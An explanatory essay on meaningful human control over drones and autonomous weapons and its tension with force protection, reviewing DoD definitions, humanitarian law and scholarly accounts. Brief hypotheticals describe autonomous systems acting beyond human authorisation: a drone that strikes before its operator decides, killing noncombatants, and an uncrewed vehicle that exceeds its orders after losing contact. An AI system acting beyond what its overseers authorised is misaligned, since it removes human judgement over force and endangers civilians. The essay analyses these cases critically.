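# Meaningful human control over remotely operated and semi-autonomous weapons, and the protection of one's own forces

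## The weapons, the two aims and the basic rules

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand, direct and can answer for a weapon's use of force, not just press a button. Governments and scholars disagree about what would satisfy it. States at the UN weapons talks in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years on possible rules, as the Turkish news site Anews reported.

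Force protection means measures that reduce the risk of death or injury to one's own military personnel. It is a major reason armies want uncrewed weapons, which are now used for much of the fighting in some wars. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts drones' share of strike missions in Ukraine at roughly 80 percent on both sides. A September 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, attributes about 70 percent of Russian casualties to drones. Both figures are estimates.

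### One strike, stage by stage

Militaries call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A slightly different division makes the human part easier to follow: find, identify, select, approve, guide, hit, assess. Selecting means choosing the particular target to attack, and approving means authorizing the attack. Before approval, Air Force staff check the likely damage to civilians and their property, and whether the attack complies with the law of war, the list of places that nobody may strike, and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force).

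One example is a strike on an army truck parked some way behind the front, using a small explosive drone that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. CSIS describe the usual team for such a strike in Ukraine as three to six people for one drone: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Someone watching video from a second, unarmed drone finds the truck. The team identifies whose it is and chooses it as the target, and the commander approves. The pilot flies the explosive drone into the truck, and the team checks the result on the video from above.

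In that version the drone is a remotely operated weapon, which means that an operator elsewhere steers it, chooses its targets and fires it over a communication link.

Now suppose jamming cuts the link a few seconds before the drone arrives. Link loss from jamming, terrain or damage is the common weakness of remotely operated weapons, and most of them crash or drift off when it happens. One remedy is terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. This software steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target. It makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon, one that, once activated, engages only targets a human operator has selected, though software may guide it to them.

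An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The commander approves a launch, an area and a kind of target, such as "military trucks", but the person who launches the weapon may not know which truck it will hit, or when or where.

| Stage | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | People watching sensor feeds | People, often with software that flags objects | The weapon's sensors, in an area a person chose |
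| Identify | People | People, often on a software suggestion | Software, by comparison with a target description |
| Select | Operator or commander | Operator or commander | Software |
| Approve | Commander | Commander | Commander approves the launch; nobody approves the particular target |
| Guide | Pilot, over the link | Pilot first, then software | Software |
| Hit | Pilot, who can break off until the link drops | Software; the operator can break off only if the link and the design allow it | Software; a supervisor may be able to stop it |
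| Assess | People | People | People, if other sensors cover the place |

Real strikes are less orderly. When the same aircraft can detect and attack a target, as an armed remotely piloted aircraft can, the U.S. Air Force expects the crew to find and identify the target almost at once, and perhaps to attack without a lengthy approval process. For some targets, the whole process has to fit into minutes. Under Air Force doctrine, a crew that loses track of a target may have to identify it again, or even find it again. A team that has lost its link cannot do that, so under terminal guidance it has to rely on the software to stay on the original target.

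The semi-autonomous category, in the middle column of the table, is broader than it may appear. Most people borrow their definitions from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy. Under the directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the selected ones and times the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore leave a person with three of the seven stages: select, approve and assess.

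That person need not see the target, either. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has no image of it, only what a computer has worked out, mostly from radar. Some missiles carry no data on the particular aircraft. They fly to a point and home in on whatever fits their parameters, and the pilot must launch them so that only the intended aircraft will be in their field of view. The pilot has still selected the target, which is enough for the category but does not settle whether the control is meaningful.

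The directive also leaves some doubt about what an operator may select. It permits a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and rules out a general type, such as any tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, tests this distinction with a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive is unclear on whether the drones may search the area for tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. If they do, it becomes hard to say that a person selected what they hit.

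### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses a different vocabulary. The "loop" is the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack, and the terms describe where a person stands in relation to it. Scharre and Horowitz apply them to one task, selecting and engaging specific targets:

- **In the loop:** a person has decided that these specific targets are to be attacked. Software may help to carry the attack out.
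- **On the loop:** software selects and engages targets, while a person watches and can step in to stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** software selects and engages targets, and nobody is in a position to watch and stop it.

Remotely operated and semi-autonomous weapons both have a person in the loop by definition. The terms "on the loop" and "out of the loop" both describe autonomous weapons. US policy classes a weapon that an operator monitors and can stop as an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", a subtype of autonomous weapon, even though the supervision makes it sound only partly autonomous.

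The first term is also looser than it appears. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition under which a robot with a human in the loop can select targets itself, as long as it uses force only on a human command. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definition, a person decides which targets to attack. Both definitions can fit when an operator clicks "yes" on a target that software has proposed, even though the operator may have decided very little.

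DiNapoli thinks the idea of the loop has outlived its usefulness now that weapon systems are so complex, and that it mainly reassures us, because we assume someone is accountable if we can find a person in or on the loop. A decade earlier, Scharre and Horowitz raised the related concern that the term means little unless one specifies which task the machine has taken over, since a toaster and a landmine both leave the human out of the loop once someone has set them. The terms describe who chose the target and whether anyone can still intervene, but not how much time that person had, how good the information was, or whether they could realistically have refused.

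US policy does not require "a human in the loop", although officials often speak as if it did. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement a myth. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no revised text appears to be public.

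### Why one aircraft can change category

These definitions depend on who selects the target rather than on the weapon's hardware, so a software update can move a modern drone from one category to another. The drone in the example began as a remotely operated weapon, and an update that added terminal guidance made it semi-autonomous. A further update that let the software choose any truck within an area would make it autonomous without changing its appearance.

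Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous in practice depends on what its operators permit it to do as well as on its software. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator makes the final decision. If units use it that way, a drone capable of autonomous attack is serving as a semi-autonomous weapon, and a change of orders could reverse that without any change to the drone. The US directive partly addresses this by requiring the senior approval for weapons with both kinds of mode and for autonomous versions of older weapons. But its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intent, which is harder to inspect than hardware. The exemption covers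 weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously.

Outsiders often cannot tell which category a weapon was in on a given day. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Accounts of Russia's V2U drone also conflict. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but writes in the same passage that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone. The V2U can probably perform some functions autonomously some of the time.

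The software that selects targets does not have to be on the aircraft. Armies increasingly run drones through battle-management programs that combine sensor feeds and assign tasks. If such a program chose the targets and passed them to simple drones, each drone would only fly where it was sent, and an inspector who examined the drones alone would find nothing autonomous. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software too. That seems right for any test of human control, since the test concerns where the choice is made.

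### The three rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, applies to all three categories of weapon. Its duties fall on people and on the parties to the conflict, not on machines. Three of its rules matter most here.

Under the rule of **distinction**, attackers may attack only combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. For example, they must distinguish an army truck from a farmer's truck and not attack the farmer's.

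The rule of **proportionality** forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns what the attacker expected beforehand and has no formula.

**Feasible precautions** are the practicable steps that attackers must take to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

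*The principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, adds that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Whether a pilot can act on such changes depends on the stage of the strike. A pilot who sees a child walk up to the truck can turn the drone away while the link holds, but not after the link is lost and terminal guidance is steering the drone.

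A weapon that nobody can call back is not unlawful for that reason alone, nor is it new. Scharre and Horowitz point out that people have fired at places they could not see since at least the invention of the catapult, and that some cruise missiles fly for hours before they hit. Commanders therefore judge beforehand what is likely to be at the target. Drone pilots have had a chance to change their minds, which most gunners never had, and the dispute is partly about whether armies may give up that chance. Lawyers also disagree about how much an attacker's own safety may count in deciding what is feasible or excessive.

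### Whose safety

Force protection, as defined above, means protecting people. Some military rules that look like force protection also cover equipment. For example, the US directive exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from senior approval when they guard bases and vehicles, whether crewed or uncrewed. Losing an uncrewed boat is still a loss, but of a different kind from losing a crew.

At least three groups of people may be safer because of a drone strike, and they need different things from the weapon.

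- **The crew who are not there.** A remotely operated aircraft has no pilot to shoot down. When Iranian forces shot down a US F-15E in April 2026, the operation to bring back its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS, so an empty cockpit protects the rescuers as well.
- **The drone team near the front.** The pilot of a small drone has left the cockpit but not the battlefield. The team has to stay within range of its link, which often means within range of the enemy. Anything that lets them work from further back, or for less time, protects them.
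- **The infantry whom the strike supports.** If enemy troops are closing in on a platoon, the platoon's safety depends on how quickly and reliably the strike arrives. Each check before approval takes time, and the soldiers on the ground bear the risk of the delay.

Remote operation is enough to protect the absent crew, who are as safe when a person chooses every target as they would be if software did. The pressure to automate further comes mostly from the other two groups.

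### The question

Getting one's own people out of danger is an old and legitimate aim, and a commander who ignored it would be failing in a duty. But pursuing it can lead to automation. CSIS writes that it makes economic and moral sense to pull people back, "first to remote-control stations and eventually onto the loop rather than in it". The first move only changes where the person sits, but after the second, the person no longer chooses the target.

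The two aims may be compatible, in that better protection for one's own forces need not reduce human control. An operator in a bunker, out of danger and with a good video feed, may judge better than a frightened pilot in a cockpit. Software that keeps a drone aimed at the chosen truck may also spare whatever is next to it.

The opposite answer is that the two aims are incompatible, at least against a capable enemy. On this view, remote operation needs a communications link, the enemy will attack it, and the army will hand one stage after another to software until no human decides on the particular target. Anyone who holds this view has to show that armies cannot stop partway, for instance at terminal guidance.

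Another possible answer is that the two aims are compatible only under stated conditions. For example, a person might have to choose each target using recent information and have enough time to refuse, and a weapon might have to be limited in how far and how long it can continue after losing its link to the operator. This answer is easy to agree with while the conditions are vague, so its defenders have to specify them and show that an army losing drone teams every week would follow them.

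## What makes human control over a weapon meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article obliging states to review new weapons. In 2012 the group called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its paper on British policy, *Killer Robots* (2013), made that ban part of a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The paper set three requirements for this control. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing a particular object as a target. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

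By May 2014, when states first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, "meaningful human control" was a major theme. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) attributes this partly to the phrase's vagueness. Officials can understand it without technical knowledge, and governments with different aims can all support it. With this phrase, they can also discuss how much control people should keep, which is easier to negotiate than the point where automation becomes autonomy. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) warns that the same vagueness can make a problem look solved. Article 36 itself accepted "appropriate" or "necessary" as alternatives to "meaningful". US policy uses "judgment" instead of "control", and the Geneva negotiators now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

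People also tend not to specify what humans should have control over. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) pointed out in 2014 that it could be the weapon, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or each individual attack. An army that has tested a weapon thoroughly and can switch it off has some control over the weapon, but may have very little over what it hits in a particular attack.

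### Two premises

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, wrote a briefing paper for the 2016 Geneva talks. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises:

- It is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control at all.
- A person who presses "fire" because a computer gives the cue, without a clear awareness of what is going on, does not have control in any substantive sense.

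Horowitz and Scharre describe a thought experiment in which a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot without knowing what the target is. Their example at the other extreme is a person who kills an enemy soldier with a sword or bare hands.

Few people dispute the premises, but almost every modern weapon falls somewhere between the examples of the light bulb and the sword. The fighter pilot in the earlier example, who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range, also acts on a computer's cue. Unlike the person in the room, however, the pilot knows what the cue means, how the missile behaves and what the situation is, and can choose not to fire.

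Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* why having a person in the loop is not enough. The person may be able to influence one part of a process while the morally important part happens elsewhere. They may also lack information or options, be in no psychological state to respond properly, or misunderstand what the system can do. Blaming them afterwards would be unfair, and a criminal court might well refuse to convict, since serious crimes usually require knowledge and intention.

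### What the main accounts require

Roff and Moyes list four conditions that give people more control over any technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It does what its users expect, avoids catastrophic failure when something breaks, and lets users find out what it is doing and why.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology, and the surroundings in which it will operate.
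- A person sets the process going while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and there is some way to intervene in time. The intervention may come from another system, and "in time" may mean anything from picoseconds to days.
- Identifiable people are accountable, and know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

All of these are matters of degree, and Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the choice of a threshold is political. They are firmer that the conditions apply to each individual attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that people have to use their judgement for each attack, at the tactical level, which is the lowest level at which the law requires anyone to judge. On this reading,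 a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

One worry is that armies with autonomous weapons will use the word "attack" so broadly that it covers, say, a week of strikes across a province. A commander could then approve the whole week in one decision while knowing almost nothing about any of the strikes. The worry is reasonable, but those who raise it don't define the limits of a single attack either. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time two strikes can be and still belong to one attack.

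Horowitz and Scharre work in the opposite direction, from practice to principle. They go through the weapons that armies already use without controversy and ask what the human contribution is in each case. Any definition that these weapons fail, they argue, will never win support and will not explain what is new about autonomy. They arrive at three components:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
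2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

Human control over a weapon can be meaningful even if no one person knows everything about the attack. A pilot may rely on the staff who chose the target, and the pilot and each member of the staff are responsible for their own part.

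Horowitz and Scharre's main opponent here is the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which proposed stricter minimum standards in 2014. Under these, a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to anything that has changed since the planning. The standards also require active thought, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply, as they do about the catapult, that armies have long used weapons without such awareness and without any way of calling them back. They consider this acceptable if the operator understands how the weapon will behave and what its limits are.

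A standard for meaningful human control based on current practice is realistic, but it is hard to use such a standard to show that a current practice is bad. Roff and Moyes leave open how far existing practice should set the norm.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their starting point from the philosophy of free will. They borrow the idea of "guidance control" from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and that would respond to good reasons for acting differently. On this view, people can be responsible for what they do even though their actions have causes. Handing part of a task to a machine therefore does not automatically end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a person to a person working through a machine, and set two necessary conditions:

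- **Tracking:** the system is able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, someone who understands the system well enough for others to hold that person responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon directly, so a highly autonomous weapon could in principle meet both. A remotely operated weapon could fail the tracking condition if, for example, the video were so poor that the pilot could not see a reason to stop.

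It is difficult to find out whether a weapon meets the tracking condition. To respond to a reason that a person would recognise, such as the presence of children next to the target, software has to detect it from pixels, and it can make mistakes that people do not. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when researchers deliberately tried to fool them. A weapon might respond properly to the right reasons in every trial and still miss one in the field because of something none of its testers had imagined.

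### Control graded by weapon and situation

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, ask what the human is there to do. They give three roles, each with its own source:

- As a **fail-safe actor**, the person prevents a malfunction or a mistake by the machine from turning into an attack on civilians or into excessive harm to them. This role follows from IHL.
- As an **accountability attractor**, the person meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge, and a commander whom the software took by surprise may have had neither.
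- As a **moral agency enactor**, the person makes sure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Enemy soldiers are among these people. The role rests on human dignity.

The argument from dignity is the most disputed. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the philosopher Susanne Burri, who thinks that an autonomous weapon shows its target no more disrespect than a lion shows its prey. They answer that she has reduced the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate, when a person can also decide to spare a legitimate target. Someone who sides with Burri can still accept the other two roles, which are enough to rule out a good deal.

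How much control the roles require depends on the weapon and the situation. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that runs from the most human control (L1) to the least (L5). The right-hand column gives their own view of where each level is acceptable.

| Level | Who does what | Where it is acceptable |
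|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| L2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Everywhere, as the default |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for targets planned in advance or for places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it | By agreed exception, for purely defensive weapons that fire at objects such as incoming rockets |
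| L5 | A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand | Nowhere, unless the area and time are so narrow that the targeting decisions are reliably a person's own |

The step from L2, where a person picks from several options, to L3, where they can only accept or reject the machine's choice, is considered important because L3 leaves the person more exposed to automation bias. States would have to agree on each exception, in a rule specifying what the weapon is for, where it may operate and how it works. Loitering, learning and swarming are reasons for more human control because they make a weapon harder to predict.

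Many "fire-and-forget" missiles lock onto a target that a person has already chosen and need no further guidance from the crew. Amoroso and Tamburrini put these at L1, the highest level of human control. The British Brimstone missile also has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a box that the operator has drawn on the map. In that mode, they find that the link between the human decision and the particular target is missing. An early version of the Brimstone had only this mode and was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target.

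### Control across an organisation

All of this mainly concerns the moment when someone uses a weapon. Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, argues that this is the wrong focus. Her research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and she describes a routine mission in some detail.

An F-16 with a pilot on board sets out to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, headquarters staff have studied the compound, validated it as a target, estimated the likely civilian harm as low, and chosen the bombs and the point of impact. The pilot receives the coordinates and flies to an area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never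 sees the target, gathers intelligence about it or carries out a legal analysis.

Considered alone, this pilot is uncomfortably similar to the person with the light bulb, even though nothing about the mission is autonomous. But many people made considered decisions about the compound. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many individuals in different phases of targeting, and that the useful question is how the whole military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions. She warns that a rule focused only on the operator could rest on a misunderstanding of how militaries work and weaken existing law.

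Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law and AI, extends the chain back to the people who write the software. Her *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, describes three groups who exercise judgement over a weapon's life cycle. Designers choose the training data, the learning method and the interface. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end its engagements. Trabucco thinks operators may have the least control of the three, although public debate treats them as the ultimate safeguard. They have to keep up with a machine, stay alert through uneventful hours and rely on what the interface shows them. She notes that an operator who reads "95 percent likely to be enemy" may respond differently from one who reads "5 percent likely not to be".

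In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Trabucco imagines a drone that asks its operator to authorise a strike on a vehicle. While the operator is still deliberating, the drone attacks, one second before the end of what it has calculated as the best conditions, and six noncombatants die. An inquiry limited to the operator would miss the people who designed a drone that can fire without an answer, and those who authorised it to strike in that area.

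The same article criticises each of Article 36's original requirements. It argues that requiring adequate information adds nothing, because the law already demands it. This is fair, but it does not count against those who see meaningful human control mainly as a way to make sure that armies obey existing law. The article also argues that requiring a positive action by an operator gives up the main advantage of autonomy. This assumes that the advantage is worth having, which campaigners doubt. Finally, it argues that accountability comes after the attack and so cannot affect how the weapon behaves. Roff and Moyes have a good answer, which is that people who know they will face consequences act differently beforehand, including those who design and test the weapon.

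A more radical proposal is to give up the word "control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that armies should treat machines the way they say they already treat junior officers. Under the doctrine of mission command, which most Western armies profess, a commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to do it. The paper gives two main reasons for extending this to machines. An enemy will jam the links on which continuous control depends, and direct control sacrifices the speed that makes armies want autonomy. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it in a slightly different sense, for sets of instructions fixed in advance, like the directives that patients write about their future medical care.

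Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a concealed route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and going around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to send a message but has no connection, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues present it as mission command working as it should.

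It matters that the ambulance in this example is unarmed. An ambulance that exceeds its instructions loses a few minutes, but an armed drone that did the same after link loss might kill people whom nobody had authorised it to attack. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, which is central to mission command, does not extend to machines. They hold the military unit as a whole accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject this, because criminal law punishes individuals and they do not regard payments by the state as a substitute.

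### What early control cannot do

Ekelhof, Trabucco and Hepworth all hold that much of the human contribution comes well before the strike. The obvious objection is that a decision made early cannot respond to later changes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to a policy they call boxed autonomy, in which commanders fix the type of target, the area and the period, and the weapon selects and attacks targets within those limits. Their example is the Israeli Harpy NG, which can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. During those hours, civilians may enter the area, or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. The commander's judgement may therefore be sound at launch but wrong some hours later, when nobody is in a position to revise it.

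Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a more formal test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this test, a commander controls an outcome if there is an available order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur in any of them without that order. To claim control, a commander therefore has to be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. That confidence falls as time passes, and it falls faster in a crowded town than in a desert.

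The reply limits what Ekelhof's point can justify but does not refute it. In her example, the compound could not move, the staff had judged the risk to civilians to be low, and headquarters could presumably have recalled the pilot by radio until the bombs dropped. Planners can decide which weapon to use, against what and within which boundaries, but they cannot account for a family who set out for a walk after the planning was finished. However widely an army distributes control, it still needs someone, or possibly something, able to notice such a change late in the attack, and how late depends on how quickly the scene can change.

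### A five-part test

Although these writers disagree, they draw on much the same elements. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace the concept of meaningful human control, take from two earlier reviews four elements that recur in its definitions: trained and informed operators, an effective means of intervention with enough time to use it, predictable and well-tested systems, and a framework of accountability. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, builds a similar framework from awareness, the choice of weapon, control over the context, predictability and accountability.

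It helps to separate time from the means of intervention, because a person can easily have one without the other. That gives five questions to ask about any weapon and procedure:

1. **Information.** Did the person who approved the attack know what the target was, what was around it and what the weapon would do, and how old was that knowledge?
2. **Time.** Did that person have long enough to think and to refuse?
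3. **Power to stop.** Can anyone call the attack off after approving it, and up to what moment?
4. **Predictable effects.** Could the people involved foresee what the weapon would do, including after link loss or a malfunction?
5. **A responsible person.** Is there an identifiable person who understood the weapon, made the decision and can fairly answer for it?

The answers cannot be added up into a score, because strength on one point makes up for weakness on another only in some cases. A short flight can make up for a weak power to stop the weapon, since less can change on the way, but good information cannot make up for a lack of time to consider it. The power to stop the weapon is the most contested of the five, because Horowitz and Scharre deny that it has to last beyond the launch.

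### The truck and the family

In another version of the strike on the army truck, with some invented details, the truck is on a country road. The commander watches it on live video for several minutes, sees only soldiers nearby, and approves a strike. The pilot flies an explosive drone towards the truck and locks its terminal guidance onto the truck. Jamming cuts the link ten seconds before impact. Five seconds later, a family comes out from behind a wall and walks up to the truck. The software keeps the drone on target, as its designers intended, and the strike kills the family along with the soldiers.

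The team had fresh information until the link failed and none afterwards. The commander had plenty of time to refuse. The team could stop the attack until ten seconds before the explosion. Everyone knew the drone would continue to the truck if it lost the link, so its behaviour was predictable, but its effect on the family was not. The commander and the pilot are easy to identify, and neither of them did anything obviously wrong.

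Horowitz and Scharre consider human control over this strike meaningful because people made an informed decision to use a weapon they understood. They see the outcome as the kind of tragedy any missile can cause.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the strike at L1, the highest level of human control, because a person chose the truck and the drone only locked onto it. This is hard to reconcile with their objection to boxed autonomy, which is that civilians may arrive after the last human decision. In this strike civilians did arrive after that decision, and for ten seconds nobody could act as the fail-safe. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that a box limited to one truck and ten seconds is narrow enough, but they do not say how wide a box would have to be to be too wide.

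The strike would meet most of Roff and Moyes's requirements, since a person ordered this particular attack, at the tactical level, using information that was still relevant. Once the drone lost its link, nobody could intervene in time, which on their view probably means less control, but not none. The strike fails ICRAC's stricter standards because nobody could perceive the family or abort the attack.

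The strike meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because the commander and the pilot understood the drone. But the commander had an overwhelming reason to break off, and no part of the system could respond to it. On a strict reading, the strike therefore fails their tracking condition and was not under meaningful human control, even though a human picked the target. By the same reasoning, software that could recognise people and turn the drone away would have increased human control, while leaving more to the machine.

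Trabucco and Ekelhof would examine earlier decisions, asking whether the designers had planned for link loss and whether the commander should have approved a strike so close to a wall that blocked the view behind it. Hepworth and colleagues would ask whether the commander's orders covered the arrival of civilians. If they did, meaningful control would depend on whether the software could carry them out.

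Read strictly, the tracking condition seems too demanding for a gap of ten seconds, since almost every artillery shell would fail it. But Horowitz and Scharre's verdict ought to depend on the length of the gap, and their three components do not mention it. If the link failed ten minutes before impact instead, and the truck drove into a market with the drone behind it, the same person would still have chosen the same target. But the commander's information would be about an empty road, and it would be hard for Horowitz and Scharre to call it sufficient. Most of the disagreement about the truck is about how long a weapon may keep acting on an old decision.

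Now suppose that the link never fails, and the family appears on the pilot's screen two seconds before impact. The pilot has a working control that would turn the drone away, so formally the pilot can still stop the strike. But that power is useful only if a person watching a small, shaking picture can recognise a family, decide and react in two seconds.

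## How much control a remote operator has

A pilot with two seconds to recognise a family has very little control. People who trust remote operation usually picture instead a large drone that circles for hours while its crew watch from a base on another continent. According to *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), the armed drones that the United States flew after September 2001 did not start the debate about meaningful human control, because people made the moral decisions, such as when to release a weapon, and the aircraft only carried them out.

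But the same chapter also counts time, information and awareness of the situation as conditions of control, and a person at the controls may lack all three.

### What distance gives and what it takes away

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a trade-off between deciding early, when the decision can go out of date, and deciding late, when there may be no time to think. The crew of a large drone seem to avoid this trade-off because they can think for hours while watching a live picture.

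Remote operators also have other people to consult. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) lists the Americans who tracked a single Afghan convoy for more than four hours: a drone crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, the crew of a gunship overhead and a special operations unit on the ground nearby. A military lawyer can join the same conversation. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching has a few seconds to decide and nobody to ask. Unlike the drone crew, the soldier may also be about to die, which is a strong reason to shoot first.

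Distance also puts the crew at a disadvantage. A camera zoomed in far enough to show what a man is carrying does not show the rest of the street. The video arrives late, by a second or more when it travels by satellite. The crew cannot call out to the people they are watching, and may not know what is normal for that place and time of day. They depend on other people's reports for everything outside the picture.

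Senior officers say that drones have greatly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports, but video can also prompt commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing. Poor control over a remote weapon can also endanger one's own forces, as in the strike described in that story, which killed Americans. A platoon was under fire in Helmand province, and the other people involved were at a Marine base in Afghanistan, the drone crew's base in Nevada, an analyst's post in Indiana and another base in California.

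There is some evidence that watching targets for longer did not make drone strikes safer for civilians overall. *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog, *Geographical Imaginations*, cites a study of Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 that found drone strikes were ten times more likely than strikes by conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. The figure is second-hand, and the drones may have had harder assignments. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a live picture and plenty of time are enough to protect civilians.

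### The distant crew and the team near the front

Most of these advantages belong to large drones. The pilot of a small explosive drone in Ukraine has minutes of battery life, a rougher picture and usually no lawyer to consult. The team are also close enough for the enemy to attack, so they lose the calm that distance is supposed to provide.

In other respects they are better placed than a crew in Nevada. They may have spent weeks on the same stretch of front, and they know which tracks the enemy uses. Their commander can look at the same screen as the pilot. With a large drone, the person who approves a strike may be thousands of kilometres from the person who is watching, and may know the target only from what the crew say over the radio. Having more viewers can make it easier to catch a mistake, but it can also make it more likely that an observation gets lost on the way to the person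 who needs it, as happened in Uruzgan.

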